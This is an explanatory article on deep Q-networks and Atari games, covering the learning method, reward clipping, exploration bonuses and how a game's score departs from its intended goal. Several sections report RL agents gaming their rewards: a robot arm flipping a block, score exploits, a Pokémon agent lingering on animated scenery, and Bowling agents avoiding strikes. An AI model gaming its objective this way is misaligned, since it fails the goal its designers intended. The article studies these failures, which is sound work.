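# Deep Q-networks that play for the score, and what they show about specifying rewards

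## How a deep Q-network learns from a game score

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward will follow each available action. The program that acts, called the agent, takes the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, developed the method. It became widely known in February 2015, when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They applied one learning procedure to 49 Atari 2600 games, and it produced agents that matched a professional games tester on many of them. The procedure learned from little more than the screen images and the score.

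In these games the reward is the change in score. The score is convenient for training because the game already computes it, it is a single number, and it mostly rises when a player plays well. But it is only a proxy for playing well. The games' designers meant the player to win the match or get out of the maze, and they attached points along the way for humans who already understood that, whereas a DQN receives the points without that understanding. Often this makes no difference, and the agent that scores the most is also the best player by anyone's standards. Sometimes the agent finds a way to score that has little to do with the game. Atari agents have therefore become a common source of small, checkable examples of the wider difficulty of expressing in numbers what one wants a machine to do.

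### Reward, return and Q-value

DQN belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards instead of examples of correct actions. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) describes the set-up as a loop. At each step, the environment (here, the game) supplies an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment returns the next observation and a *reward*, which is a single number.

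The *state* is the game's situation at a given step, including anything that affects what can happen next. An *action* is one of the available moves, such as pushing the joystick left or pressing the button. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

Training favours actions that lead to a high *return*, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, fixes how much less. It is a number below 1 (0.99 in DQN), and every further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by it:

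$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 decisions later than another counts about 37% as much. DQN makes 15 decisions per second of play, so 100 decisions take a little under seven seconds.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. For the best possible policy, it is usually written $Q^*(s,a)$, where $s$ is the state and $a$ is the action. A player who knew $Q^*$ could play optimally just by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

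Mnih and colleagues published a trace of such values from a DQN playing Pong, the table-tennis game, where winning a point is worth 1 and losing one is worth −1. While the ball was still approaching the agent's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7, because the agent had time to do anything and rallies like this one had usually gone well. A moment later, the paddle had to start moving up. The value of "up" stayed high, but the value of "down" dropped to about −0.9 because pressing "down" now meant missing the ball. Once the agent had returned the shot and the ball had passed the opponent, the value of every action reflected the point the agent was about to win, whatever it did.

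### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way of estimating $Q^*$ from experience, without knowing the rules of the game. It rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever chance there is in the game. In words, the value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. The true values satisfy this equation in every state. Estimates generally do not, and Q-learning corrects them a little at a time. After each step, it computes a *target*, written $y$, from the reward and the next state:

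$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the target:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, decides how far the estimate moves towards the target.

Suppose the current estimate for some action is 2.0. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, which is 1.97 above the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from 2.0 to 2.197. If the same thing happened ten times in a row and the 3.0 never changed, the estimate would reach about 3.28. Small steps make learning slow, but they also keep one lucky or unlucky outcome from outweighing all the earlier ones.

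The 3.0 in this sum is an estimate, and only the reward of 1 was observed. Q-learning therefore uses one estimate to correct another, which is called bootstrapping. This spreads the effect of a reward backwards through play. Suppose that one decision earlier the agent moved and scored nothing, and that the action just updated is the best one available next. The target for that earlier move used to be 0.99 × 2.0, or 1.98. It is now 0.99 × 2.197, or about 2.175. After enough play, moves that lead to points many steps later acquire high values, even though they score nothing immediately.

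If the episode ends on a step, there is no next state and the target is the reward alone. In the example, the target would then be 1 instead of 3.97, and the estimate would fall from 2.0 to 1.9. The choice of what counts as an ending therefore affects the values that the agent learns.

The update uses the maximum estimated value over the next actions, even if the agent did not choose the best one. The agent can therefore act partly at random and still learn the values of non-random play. It can also learn from old experience, gathered when it played quite differently, and DQN relies on this heavily.

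### The Arcade Learning Environment

The agent plays the games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), free software that runs Atari 2600 games as tests for learning programs. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built it around an existing emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The Atari 2600, released in 1977, has 128 bytes of working memory and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels. Its joystick and single button allow 18 actions, including doing nothing. Games run at 60 frames a second.

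The ALE turns each game into a reinforcement-learning problem by adding a layer to the emulator. This layer includes code for each game that reads the score and detects when the game is over. The reward at each step is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An *episode* runs from the reset to the end of the game. The ALE can also end an episode after a set number of frames, because a few games might otherwise go on for ever.

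Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied enough to test general ability, interesting enough to resemble real problems, and made by an independent party, so that no experimenter could tailor the test to a favourite method. Because of that independence, the people who set the scoring of Atari games around 1980 designed it for people playing at home, with little thought of a program that would play for weeks and repeat whatever earned points.

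The Atari 2600 console has no source of randomness. Every game starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same result, so a program could score well by memorising one good sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action in place of the new one. In the versions recommended on the Farama Foundation's current *Environments* page, the chance of a repeat is 25%. The 2015 DQN played the older, deterministic games, and its testers varied the openings by inserting idle moves.

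### The 2015 network, step by step

For a small problem, Q-learning can keep a table with one estimate for each combination of state and action. Atari games have too many states for this. The console's memory holds 1,024 bits, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents, and although most of those never occur in play, no agent could visit the rest often enough to fill in a table. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that computes an estimate for any screen, including screens that did not appear in training.

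The network's input is a stack of the four most recent processed images of the screen, since a single image cannot show which way a ball is moving. Atari games draw some objects only on alternate frames, so the software first takes the maximum value of each pixel over two successive frames to remove the flicker. It then converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.

The network outputs one number for each action, the estimated Q-value. It has three layers of image filters and a layer of 512 units between its input and output, with about 1.5 million adjustable weights in total. Earlier designs took the action as an input along with the image, so they needed a separate pass through the network for every action. DQN computes the values for all the actions, which number between 4 and 18 depending on the game, in one pass.

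The weights start out random, so the first estimates are meaningless. An agent that always trusted them would also never discover actions that were wrongly rated low. Training therefore starts with only random actions. Their share falls steadily from 100% to 10% over the first million decisions and stays at 10% until training ends. The rest of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Each chosen action lasts for four frames. Mnih and colleagues describe the schedule as lasting a million "frames", but they count only those on which the agent makes a decision. Hessel and colleagues give the same schedule as 4 million frames. Trying actions that do not look best, in order to find better ones, is called *exploration*, and taking occasional random actions is one of its simplest forms.

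The agent records each step as four items: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A *replay memory* holds the most recent million records, and the training program draws 32 of them at random for each update, so one record can be used many times. Random drawing also breaks up runs of nearly identical frames, from which a network learns inefficiently. Mnih and colleagues also worried about feedback between the network's estimates and its training data. If the estimates currently favour moving left, new data will come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the estimates then switch to favour moving right, the data will switch too. Such feedback can trap the network in a poor solution or make its estimates grow without limit. A large memory reduces these swings by averaging over many earlier phases of play.

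For each of the 32 records, the program computes a target, as in the numerical example, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the squared difference between the target and the network's estimate. For stability, it limits each difference to the range from −1 to 1, so the difference of 1.97 in the example would count as 1.

Unlike changing one entry in a table, changing the weights of a network shifts its estimates for other states too, especially for states that look similar, such as the very next one. If training raises the estimate of 2.0, the 3.0 for the next state may drift up to 3.1. The target then moves from 3.97 to about 4.07, so it rises as the estimate moves towards it. To deal with this, DQN takes the values of next states from a second copy of the network, the *target network*. The program keeps this copy fixed while the main network trains, refreshing it only at intervals.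 DQN performed worse when Mnih and colleagues switched off the replay memory or the target network.

The researchers trained a separate network for each game, using the same architecture and settings, which they had chosen through informal trials on five of the games. Training took 50 million decisions per game, or about 38 days of play. During testing, 5% of actions were still random. The human standard was a professional tester who had practised each game for around two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, DQN passed 75% on 29 of the 49 games, and it outscored the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43. The results are strong, but they only count points and don't show how the agent earned them.

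The values inside the network give some idea of what it had learned to pick out. In Space Invaders, it gave high values to screens full of enemy ships and to screens with hardly any left, and lower values to half-cleared screens. Mnih and colleagues explain that nearly empty screens were valuable because clearing the last few ships brings on a new screenful, which means more points to come.

Later members of the DQN family keep this basic design, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives DQN one chapter and its successors another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) presents Double DQN, in which the main network picks the best next action but the target network estimates its value. This reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate, which arises because the target takes a maximum and the largest of several noisy estimates is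 usually too high. If 18 actions were all equal in value and the errors in their estimates were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the largest estimate would be too high by 0.89 on average.

Rainbow, the agent that Hessel and colleagues built, combines this correction with five other changes: it replays surprising records more often, estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, adds up three steps of actual reward before relying on an estimate, predicts the whole spread of possible returns, and explores using adjustable noise inside the network. It matched DQN's best median result after 7 million frames, while DQN trains for 200 million. Neither agent changes what earns reward.

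### What the designer supplies

Mnih and colleagues listed what they had built into the system: the score, the number of actions (but not what each one does), the number of lives left, and the fact that its input would be images. This is very little compared with earlier Atari programs, but people still made several decisions about how to turn the score on the screen into the number that the network trains on.

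Scores vary widely in scale between games. The 2015 DQN used *reward clipping*, which replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1, so that the same step size would work for all of them. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this could affect performance, since the agent can no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one.

Discounting is also a design choice. Players and researchers who compare agents use the final score, in which every point counts equally no matter when it is scored. Machado and colleagues report that agents nevertheless tend to reach higher final scores when they train on the discounted sum, which discourages them from putting off scoring.

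During training on games with several lives, the 2015 DQN treated the loss of one life as the end of the episode, so its targets left out any reward from the remaining lives. This was meant to teach the agent to stay alive. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game ends, partly because using the loss of a life relies on game-specific information and partly because its benefit is doubtful.

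Between them these decisions make the quantity in training differ from the quantity in testing:

| | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a reward | cut to between −1 and 1 | the full change in score |
| Later rewards | weight shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per decision | full weight |
| End of an episode | loss of a life, or the end of the game | the end of the game, or five minutes of play |
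| Random actions | from 100% down to 10% | 5% |

In some games, including Bowling and Private Eye, such choices affect which strategy is best, whether or not the score is the right thing to measure.

### Designed reward and intended goal

The *designed reward* is the number used in the Q-learning update, such as the clipped change in score. The *intended goal* is what the designer wanted the agent to do, whether or not the designed reward captures it. The learning procedure has access only to the designed reward, so a mismatch between the two does not affect the Q-learning update.

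A DQN plays much like an "achiever", one of four types into which the British game designer Richard Bartle sorted players of MUDs (multi-user dungeons, the text-based ancestors of today's online role-playing games) in 1996. The others were explorers, socialisers and killers. *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades* drew these types from a bulletin-board debate of 1989–90, in which some 30 experienced players of one MUD argued about what people wanted from the game. Achievers mainly aim to gather points and rise in levels. They explore only to find new treasure or better ways of getting points, whereas explorers consider scoring a chore. A DQN resembles an achiever because points are the only reward in its update, so finding a new part of the game adds nothing to its estimates unless it leads to points. The analogy applies only to behaviour. Bartle was writing about what people enjoy and take pride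 in, and thought that most players leaned a little towards all four types. Nothing in the DQN algorithm corresponds to enjoyment or to a wish for points. The program computes a value for each action and takes the action with the largest value. Whether a trained network can sensibly be said to "seek" reward is a separate question, which depends on what it has learned.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a paper about exploration in Atari games, defines a *score exploit* as a way of playing that maximises the score "without achieving the game's stated objective". An appendix sorts the games by how hard they are to explore. Where occasional random actions are enough to find a high-scoring policy, it also records whether that policy is a score exploit. It gives eight games that label, including Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest and Road Runner, and uses Boxing as a contrasting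 case. The paper describes the classification as rough, and the table lists labels without describing the play behind them, so it is more useful for choosing which games to examine than as evidence about any particular game.

A year later, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reproduced the table with a looser definition, under which agents reach superhuman scores "without necessarily playing the game as a human would". An agent that won a boxing match in a style no person would adopt would meet this definition even though it had fully achieved the object of the game. The 2016 wording is better for judging rewards because it depends on whether the agent achieved that object rather than on how human its play looked.

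*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is the wider term: earning a high designed reward in a way that fails the intended goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, had collected around 60 examples, from robotics and simulation as well as from games. In one of them, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is difficult. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face, and so earned the reward. (The learner was a variant of the deterministic policy gradient method, not a DQN. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes that method as the analogue of DQN for continuous control.)

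Whether a score exploit in an Atari game is also specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people who use the games to compare learning algorithms want to know how well each algorithm pursues the objective it is given. For that purpose a loophole does no harm, and finding one may even be a good sign. The same behaviour becomes a problem when someone needs an agent to stack blocks. Machado and colleagues are more uneasy about the benchmark itself. They warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what people would regard as the main goal, so a high score need not indicate progress in AI. Both positions seem right, because finding a loophole shows that an algorithm optimises well but not that it could learn the game described in the manual.

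Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward, so an agent that exploits a simulator bug is gaming the specification just as the arm that flipped the block was. Repairing an agent requires finer distinctions. The reward function may reward the wrong thing. The game software may have a bug that awards unintended points. The reward may be sound but the learning process may fail, as when random actions never reach the first reward. Or the network may have learned to rely on a feature of the screen that correlated with reward during training but no longer does when the game changes. It is often impossible to distinguish these cases by the final score, and a new reward function would fix only the first.

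## Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge: where the score guides learning and where it does not

In Breakout, more points mean better play. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball knocks out is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row, with the highest rows worth the most. Nothing else scores, and the player loses one of five lives each time the ball gets past the paddle. An agent can therefore raise its score only by returning the ball and removing bricks, which is also the object of the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, the score also rewards good play, but so rarely that the 2015 DQN learned nothing from it.

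### The tunnel in Breakout

After 600 episodes of training, DQN played Breakout in a way that Mnih and colleagues call optimal. It hit the ball repeatedly at one side of the wall until it opened a tunnel. The ball then bounced around behind the wall, knocking out many bricks while the paddle rarely had to return it. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a DeepMind post that accompanied the paper, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) cite the tunnel as an example of a "surprisingly far-sighted" strategy.

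Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's value estimates over one such stretch of play. While the agent was still clearing the lowest bricks, the estimate was about 17, with a small peak for each brick. It rose to about 21 when the ball was about to break through, before any of the extra bricks had fallen. Once the ball was behind the wall, the estimate passed 23.

These values count bricks instead of points, because reward clipping reduces the 4-point and 7-point rewards to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, removing one brick every six decisions indefinitely gives a return of about 17, and removing one every four or five gives about 23. The real rates may have been lower, since DQN tends to overestimate values. But the choice of action depends only on the order of the estimates, and the network correctly rated an open tunnel above an intact wall.

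The update rule can produce this strategy without any planning. Eventually, a ball gets behind the wall by luck, and the replay memory then holds records of the ball breaking bricks in quick succession. Training on those records raises the value of screens with the ball behind the wall. Bootstrapping passes part of the increase back to screens with a nearly finished gap, and from there to paddle movements that send the ball towards the gap. The rise in value just before the breakthrough fits this account.

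DQN also earns rewards while it digs the tunnel. Each brick there earns as much as a brick anywhere else, so the agent gave up no reward by concentrating on one side, and "far-sighted" is a slightly generous description. Clipping did no harm here, because getting the ball to the top rows helps whether the agent counts points or bricks. Those rows are worth more points, and bricks fall fastest there.

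In Breakout, DQN averaged 401.2 points, compared with 31.8 for the human tester, according to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a summary of the 2015 paper. DQN's score is roughly 1,300% on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%.

### What "human-level" meant

The term "human-level" in the 2015 paper's title is based on the same scale. Because the threshold was 75%, a game could count as human-level even if the human tester clearly outscored the network. Results varied widely between games. Papernotes lists 1,707.9% for Boxing, 2.5% for Private Eye and a score of 0 for Montezuma's Revenge.

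The tester's two hours of practice per game set a modest standard. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argue that claims of superhuman play based on this standard are misleading. They replaced the tester's scores with the world records that the website Twin Galaxies lists for 58 of the games. The median record is about 4,400% on the old scale, which means that in half of the games the record-holder beat random play by at least 44 times the tester's margin.

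Toromanoff and colleagues then built an improved Rainbow, called Rainbow-IQN, which predicts the spread of possible returns more flexibly. They rated it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the world record. Its median score across the games was 3.1%, though it beat the record in four of them. The 2015 DQN's average in Breakout, where the record is 864 points, would rate about 46% on this scale, so DQN's best-known game makes it look better than it was overall.

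World records are a harsh standard. Each is the best of a great many attempts by enthusiasts, often over several hours, and some Atari games let a skilled player keep scoring indefinitely. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours. But playing time explains little of the gap, since removing a limit of five minutes per game raised the median only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

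Changing the test conditions lowered the original Rainbow's median score by almost as much as the difference between DQN and Rainbow under equal conditions. Its published scores give a median of 4.2% of the record. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions and the other conditions that Machado and colleagues recommend, the median fell to 2.6%. These figures describe the agents of 2019, not current ones.

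Toromanoff and colleagues give weak exploration as one reason for the low scores. In Kangaroo, their agent learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Clipping may have made this worse, because a larger reward for changing level would count the same as a small one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the difficulty begins before the agent has scored any points.

### A game with almost no points to learn from

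In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple. The first level alone has 24 rooms, most of them dangerous. The first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down ladders, cross by a rope and get past a rolling skull, none of which earns points. Researchers call rewards that come this rarely *sparse*.

Until the agent touches the key, every reward in its replay memory is 0. Each target is then 0 plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state. Since no reward has ever raised that value, the estimates settle near 0 for every action. The agent still takes the action with the highest estimate, but the small differences between estimates come from chance variation in the network's weights, so it can earn its first reward only by luck.

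Suppose, as a simplification, that reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge takes 20 good choices in a row, and that a random action has a one-in-three chance of being good enough each time. Random play would then succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts. DQN's training lasted 50 million decisions, and each attempt uses many of them. In Breakout, by contrast, an agent that moves its paddle at random hits the ball now and then and scores within seconds.

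The scoring in Montezuma's Revenge fits the intended goal reasonably well, because an agent could not score highly without collecting keys, opening doors and getting through the rooms. DQN's score of 0 reflects a failure of the learning process rather than a flaw in the scoring, since random actions almost never produced a reward to learn from.

People can make progress in Montezuma's Revenge because they bring prior knowledge to it. As Toromanoff and colleagues point out, Atari's designers could rely on players to climb a ladder or avoid a skull without earning points for it. They list 4,753 points as the usual human baseline for the game and 1,219,200 as the world record.

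### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

One remedy is to reward the agent for exploring. In small problems, programs have long done this by counting how often the agent has been in each state and adding a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. But in Atari games the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so nearly every count would be 0. A familiar room with an enemy one pixel to the left would earn as large a bonus as a room the agent had never entered.

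*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, a DeepMind paper, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, an estimate of how often the agent has seen screens like the current one. The estimate comes from a density model, a program that learns from past screens how probable each new one is. The paper's model shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey and predicted each pixel from its neighbours.

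Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it would assign to the same screen after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be the number of earlier sightings, $\hat N$, divided by the total number of screens, $\hat n$. One more sighting would add 1 to both:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

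The model supplies ρ and ρ′, and solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A screen counts as familiar when seeing it again hardly changes the probability the model assigns to it. The pseudo-count is 1 if another sighting raises that probability from 1% to 1.98%, and about 25 if it raises it from 25% to 25.74%.

The researchers tested this on Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. They made the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk upwards for 250,000, and repeat. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew with each crossing, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true visit counts, but they grew roughly in proportion to them. The starting position kept a higher count than the far side.

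The bonus for a screen is then

$$r^+ = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

The researchers chose the 0.05 after a rough search over several values, and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A completely new screen earns a bonus of 0.5, half the largest reward that clipping allows. The bonus drops to about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and to 0.005 at 100. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent now receives a bonus for getting down the first ladder, and the Q-learning update can pass that value back to the moves that led there.

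A Double DQN given the bonus learned to travel consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, a quarter of the training that the 2015 DQN received. One run was regularly scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero and never reached most of the level.

Besides adding the bonus, the researchers changed the learning target, mixing the usual one with the *Monte Carlo return*, the discounted sum of rewards that the agent went on to receive in that episode. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* tested the two changes separately. In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither gave a significant benefit alone, but together they led to rapid progress. The likely reason is that the bonus for a new screen fades quickly and one-step updates carry its effect back too slowly, while a Monte Carlo return credits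 all the earlier moves of the episode at once.

That paper also replaced the first density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts images more accurately. The table compares the best scores of the agents with a bonus, from 150 million frames of training, with the published scores of the 2015 DQN. It covers the seven games that the researchers class as hard to explore and sparse in rewards.

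| Game | DQN | DQN with the first bonus | DQN with the PixelCNN bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

The better image model lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge and raised it in four of the other games. The apparent improvement in Pitfall! probably means little. Toromanoff and colleagues note that random exploration in that game loses far more points than it gains, so agents effectively learn to do nothing, which scores 0.

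### How far bonuses help in other games

A comparison with the 2015 DQN favours the newer agents because they differ from it in more than the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared four kinds of bonus more evenly, adding each to the same version of Rainbow and training each agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts, and the other two rewarded the agent when a neural network made large errors on the agent's observations, on the theory that errors are larger in unfamiliar places.

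In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with any of the four exploration bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and often went further, while Rainbow did badly when it explored only by taking occasional random actions. The original pseudo-count bonus reached about 5,000 points, as good as the newer methods.

The bonuses' advantage mostly disappeared in other games. In five of six hard exploration games, they did no better than occasional random actions, and in Gravitar random actions did much better. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that some of these games were considered hard to explore only because the 2015 DQN failed at them. A stronger agent, better at connecting rewards with the actions that led to them, could make progress without a bonus.

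Exploration bonuses were also tested in games where exploration had never been a problem, including Asterix, Beam Rider and Space Invaders. The pseudo-count bonuses lowered scores in these games, except in Seaquest. The error-based bonuses generally did about as well as random exploration. An agent can already learn from the points in such games, and a bonus rewards it for something other than playing well.

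This is evidence that success in Montezuma's Revenge does not prove a method works generally, though it is less decisive about the bonuses themselves. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge alone and used the same settings in other games. That is a fair test of robustness, but it may understate how well each bonus could do with separate tuning. They also left out some techniques that originally accompanied one of the error-based bonuses, and they acknowledge that other researchers train for ten times as long.

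Go-Explore, another method from the same period, records promising situations and returns to them to explore further. It set a new best score in Montezuma's Revenge by removing randomness from the game during training. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred to train and test under the same conditions because randomness can't be removed from real tasks.

### The bonus as a second designed reward

When an agent has an exploration bonus, its designed reward is the game's points plus the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus mostly helps, since entering a new room is usually progress. In one experiment in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, agents trained on the bonus alone still reached high scores.

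Even there, the bonus does not always lead the agent toward points. The PixelCNN model keeps adjusting to recent screens, so changing rooms always earns a small bonus, however often the agent has done it before. One agent routinely went back to the right-hand side of a room with torches, where there were no points to gain, to "take in the sights", as the paper puts it. Enlarging the bonus sped up exploration but could make training unstable. If the bonus is so large that clipping cuts it to 1 on almost every screen, it no longer distinguishes new screens from old ones.

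A much clearer failure comes from Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player travels between towns, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The most important milestones are victories over "gym leaders", and an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before the first one. The programmer Peter Whidden therefore rewarded his agent for seeing new screens. (It was not a DQN. Whidden used proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value.)

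*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes Whidden's description of a program that rewarded an agent for reaching new screens. The program kept a store of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none matched within a set threshold, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the store. At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about.

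The moving water, flowers and people kept producing screens that the program counted as new. If the water had 8 phases, the flowers had 4, and two people could each stand in 20 places, all independently, the same spot would produce 12,800 different pictures. The agent could collect rewards there much more easily than by travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for a new screen so that small differences no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

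Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that never stops watching a television because the picture keeps changing. Dharna and colleagues attribute Whidden's case to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the game, and an agent that took raw pixels as input. Changing any one of these would have prevented the problem in this case. But they doubt that describing the screen at a higher level, as "flowers" instead of pixels, would solve the problem in general, because an agent might then find ways to produce novelty in the descriptions.

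This is the reverse of DQN's failure in Montezuma's Revenge, because here the learning process worked well and the reward was wrong. Whidden wanted the agent to explore the map, and rewarded changes in pixels as a stand-in. The same reward had another gap, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*. Fighting and catching creatures brought up little new scenery, so the agent ran away from every encounter until Whidden added further rewards. Even then, it needed 7,000 hours of play to beat the first gym, and after 50,000 hours it had not found the second.

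## Bowling and Private Eye: how adjusting the reward changes the best strategy

Reward clipping changed only the size of the rewards in Breakout, but in Bowling it also changes the best way to play. The Atari game follows the ordinary rules of ten-pin bowling, so an agent trained on its actual score would have good reason to aim for strikes. DQN trains on a clipped score, in which knocking down ten pins with a ball is worth no more than knocking down one. The problem comes from the clipping that researchers added between the game's scoring and the learning procedure, both of which are sound.

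### Why DQN clips rewards

Clipping lets DQN use the same step size in games that score on very different scales. No reward in Pong is larger than 1, while eating one ghost in the maze game Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

The size of a reward matters because it affects how far each update moves the network's weights. If every reward in a game doubles, the errors in the network's estimates double too. The weights in the last layer also have to double to produce the larger estimates, and because the errors pass back through those weights, corrections to the earlier layers become four times as large. A step size that suits Pong could wreck a network learning a game with rewards in the thousands.

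Van Hasselt and colleagues measured typical update sizes for Double DQN on 57 games. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of games, the sizes differed by a factor of more than a million without reward clipping and almost 10,000 with it. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) shows how much clipping can matter when a single network is trained to play all 57 games. The agent was IMPALA, which, unlike a DQN, learns a policy directly alongside its value estimates. Its median score reached about 60% of the human level with clipped rewards but stayed close to 0% with the original rewards.

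An agent with clipped rewards learns to score often, regardless of how much it scores each time. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, which is why clipping usually works. In most of them, a player who scores more often also gets more points, but Bowling is an exception.

### Bowling without strikes

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, imagine a game of Bowling with a single throw. With clipped rewards, any throw that hits at least one pin is optimal.

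The full game has ten frames with two tries in each, according to the Farama Foundation's page on Bowling. Knocking down all ten pins on the first try is a strike, and knocking them down in two is a spare. Under ten-pin rules, a strike scores 10 plus the pins that the next two balls knock down, and a spare scores 10 plus the pins from the next ball. A perfect game scores 300. A bowler who never makes a strike or a spare can score at most 90, from nine pins in each frame.

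Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow and their improved version of it, and report that the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. They explain that the best human play, ten strikes in a row, earns a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent does better by knocking pins down one at a time. This explanation is broadly right, but a score of 300 takes twelve strikes, because a strike in the last frame earns two extra balls. Ten strikes followed by two misses would score 270.

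The game may add points to the displayed score in several steps, so the clipped total also depends on when it adds them. The table compares a perfect game with one in which each of 20 balls knocks down one pin, under four possible timings.

| When the game adds the points | Clipped total for twelve strikes (300 points) | Clipped total for one pin per ball (20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| After every ball, including any bonus | 12 | 20 |
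| After every ball, but for a strike only after the next two balls | 10 | 20 |
| Once per frame, when its total is final | 10 | 10 |
| After every ball, but for a run of strikes only when the run ends | 1 | 20 |

Under the adjusted reward, bowling strikes is never the better strategy. With one reward per frame the totals are equal, but discounting then favours the weaker bowler, because the points for a strike arrive only after two more balls. If each ball takes ten seconds, that delay reduces the weight of the reward to about 5%.

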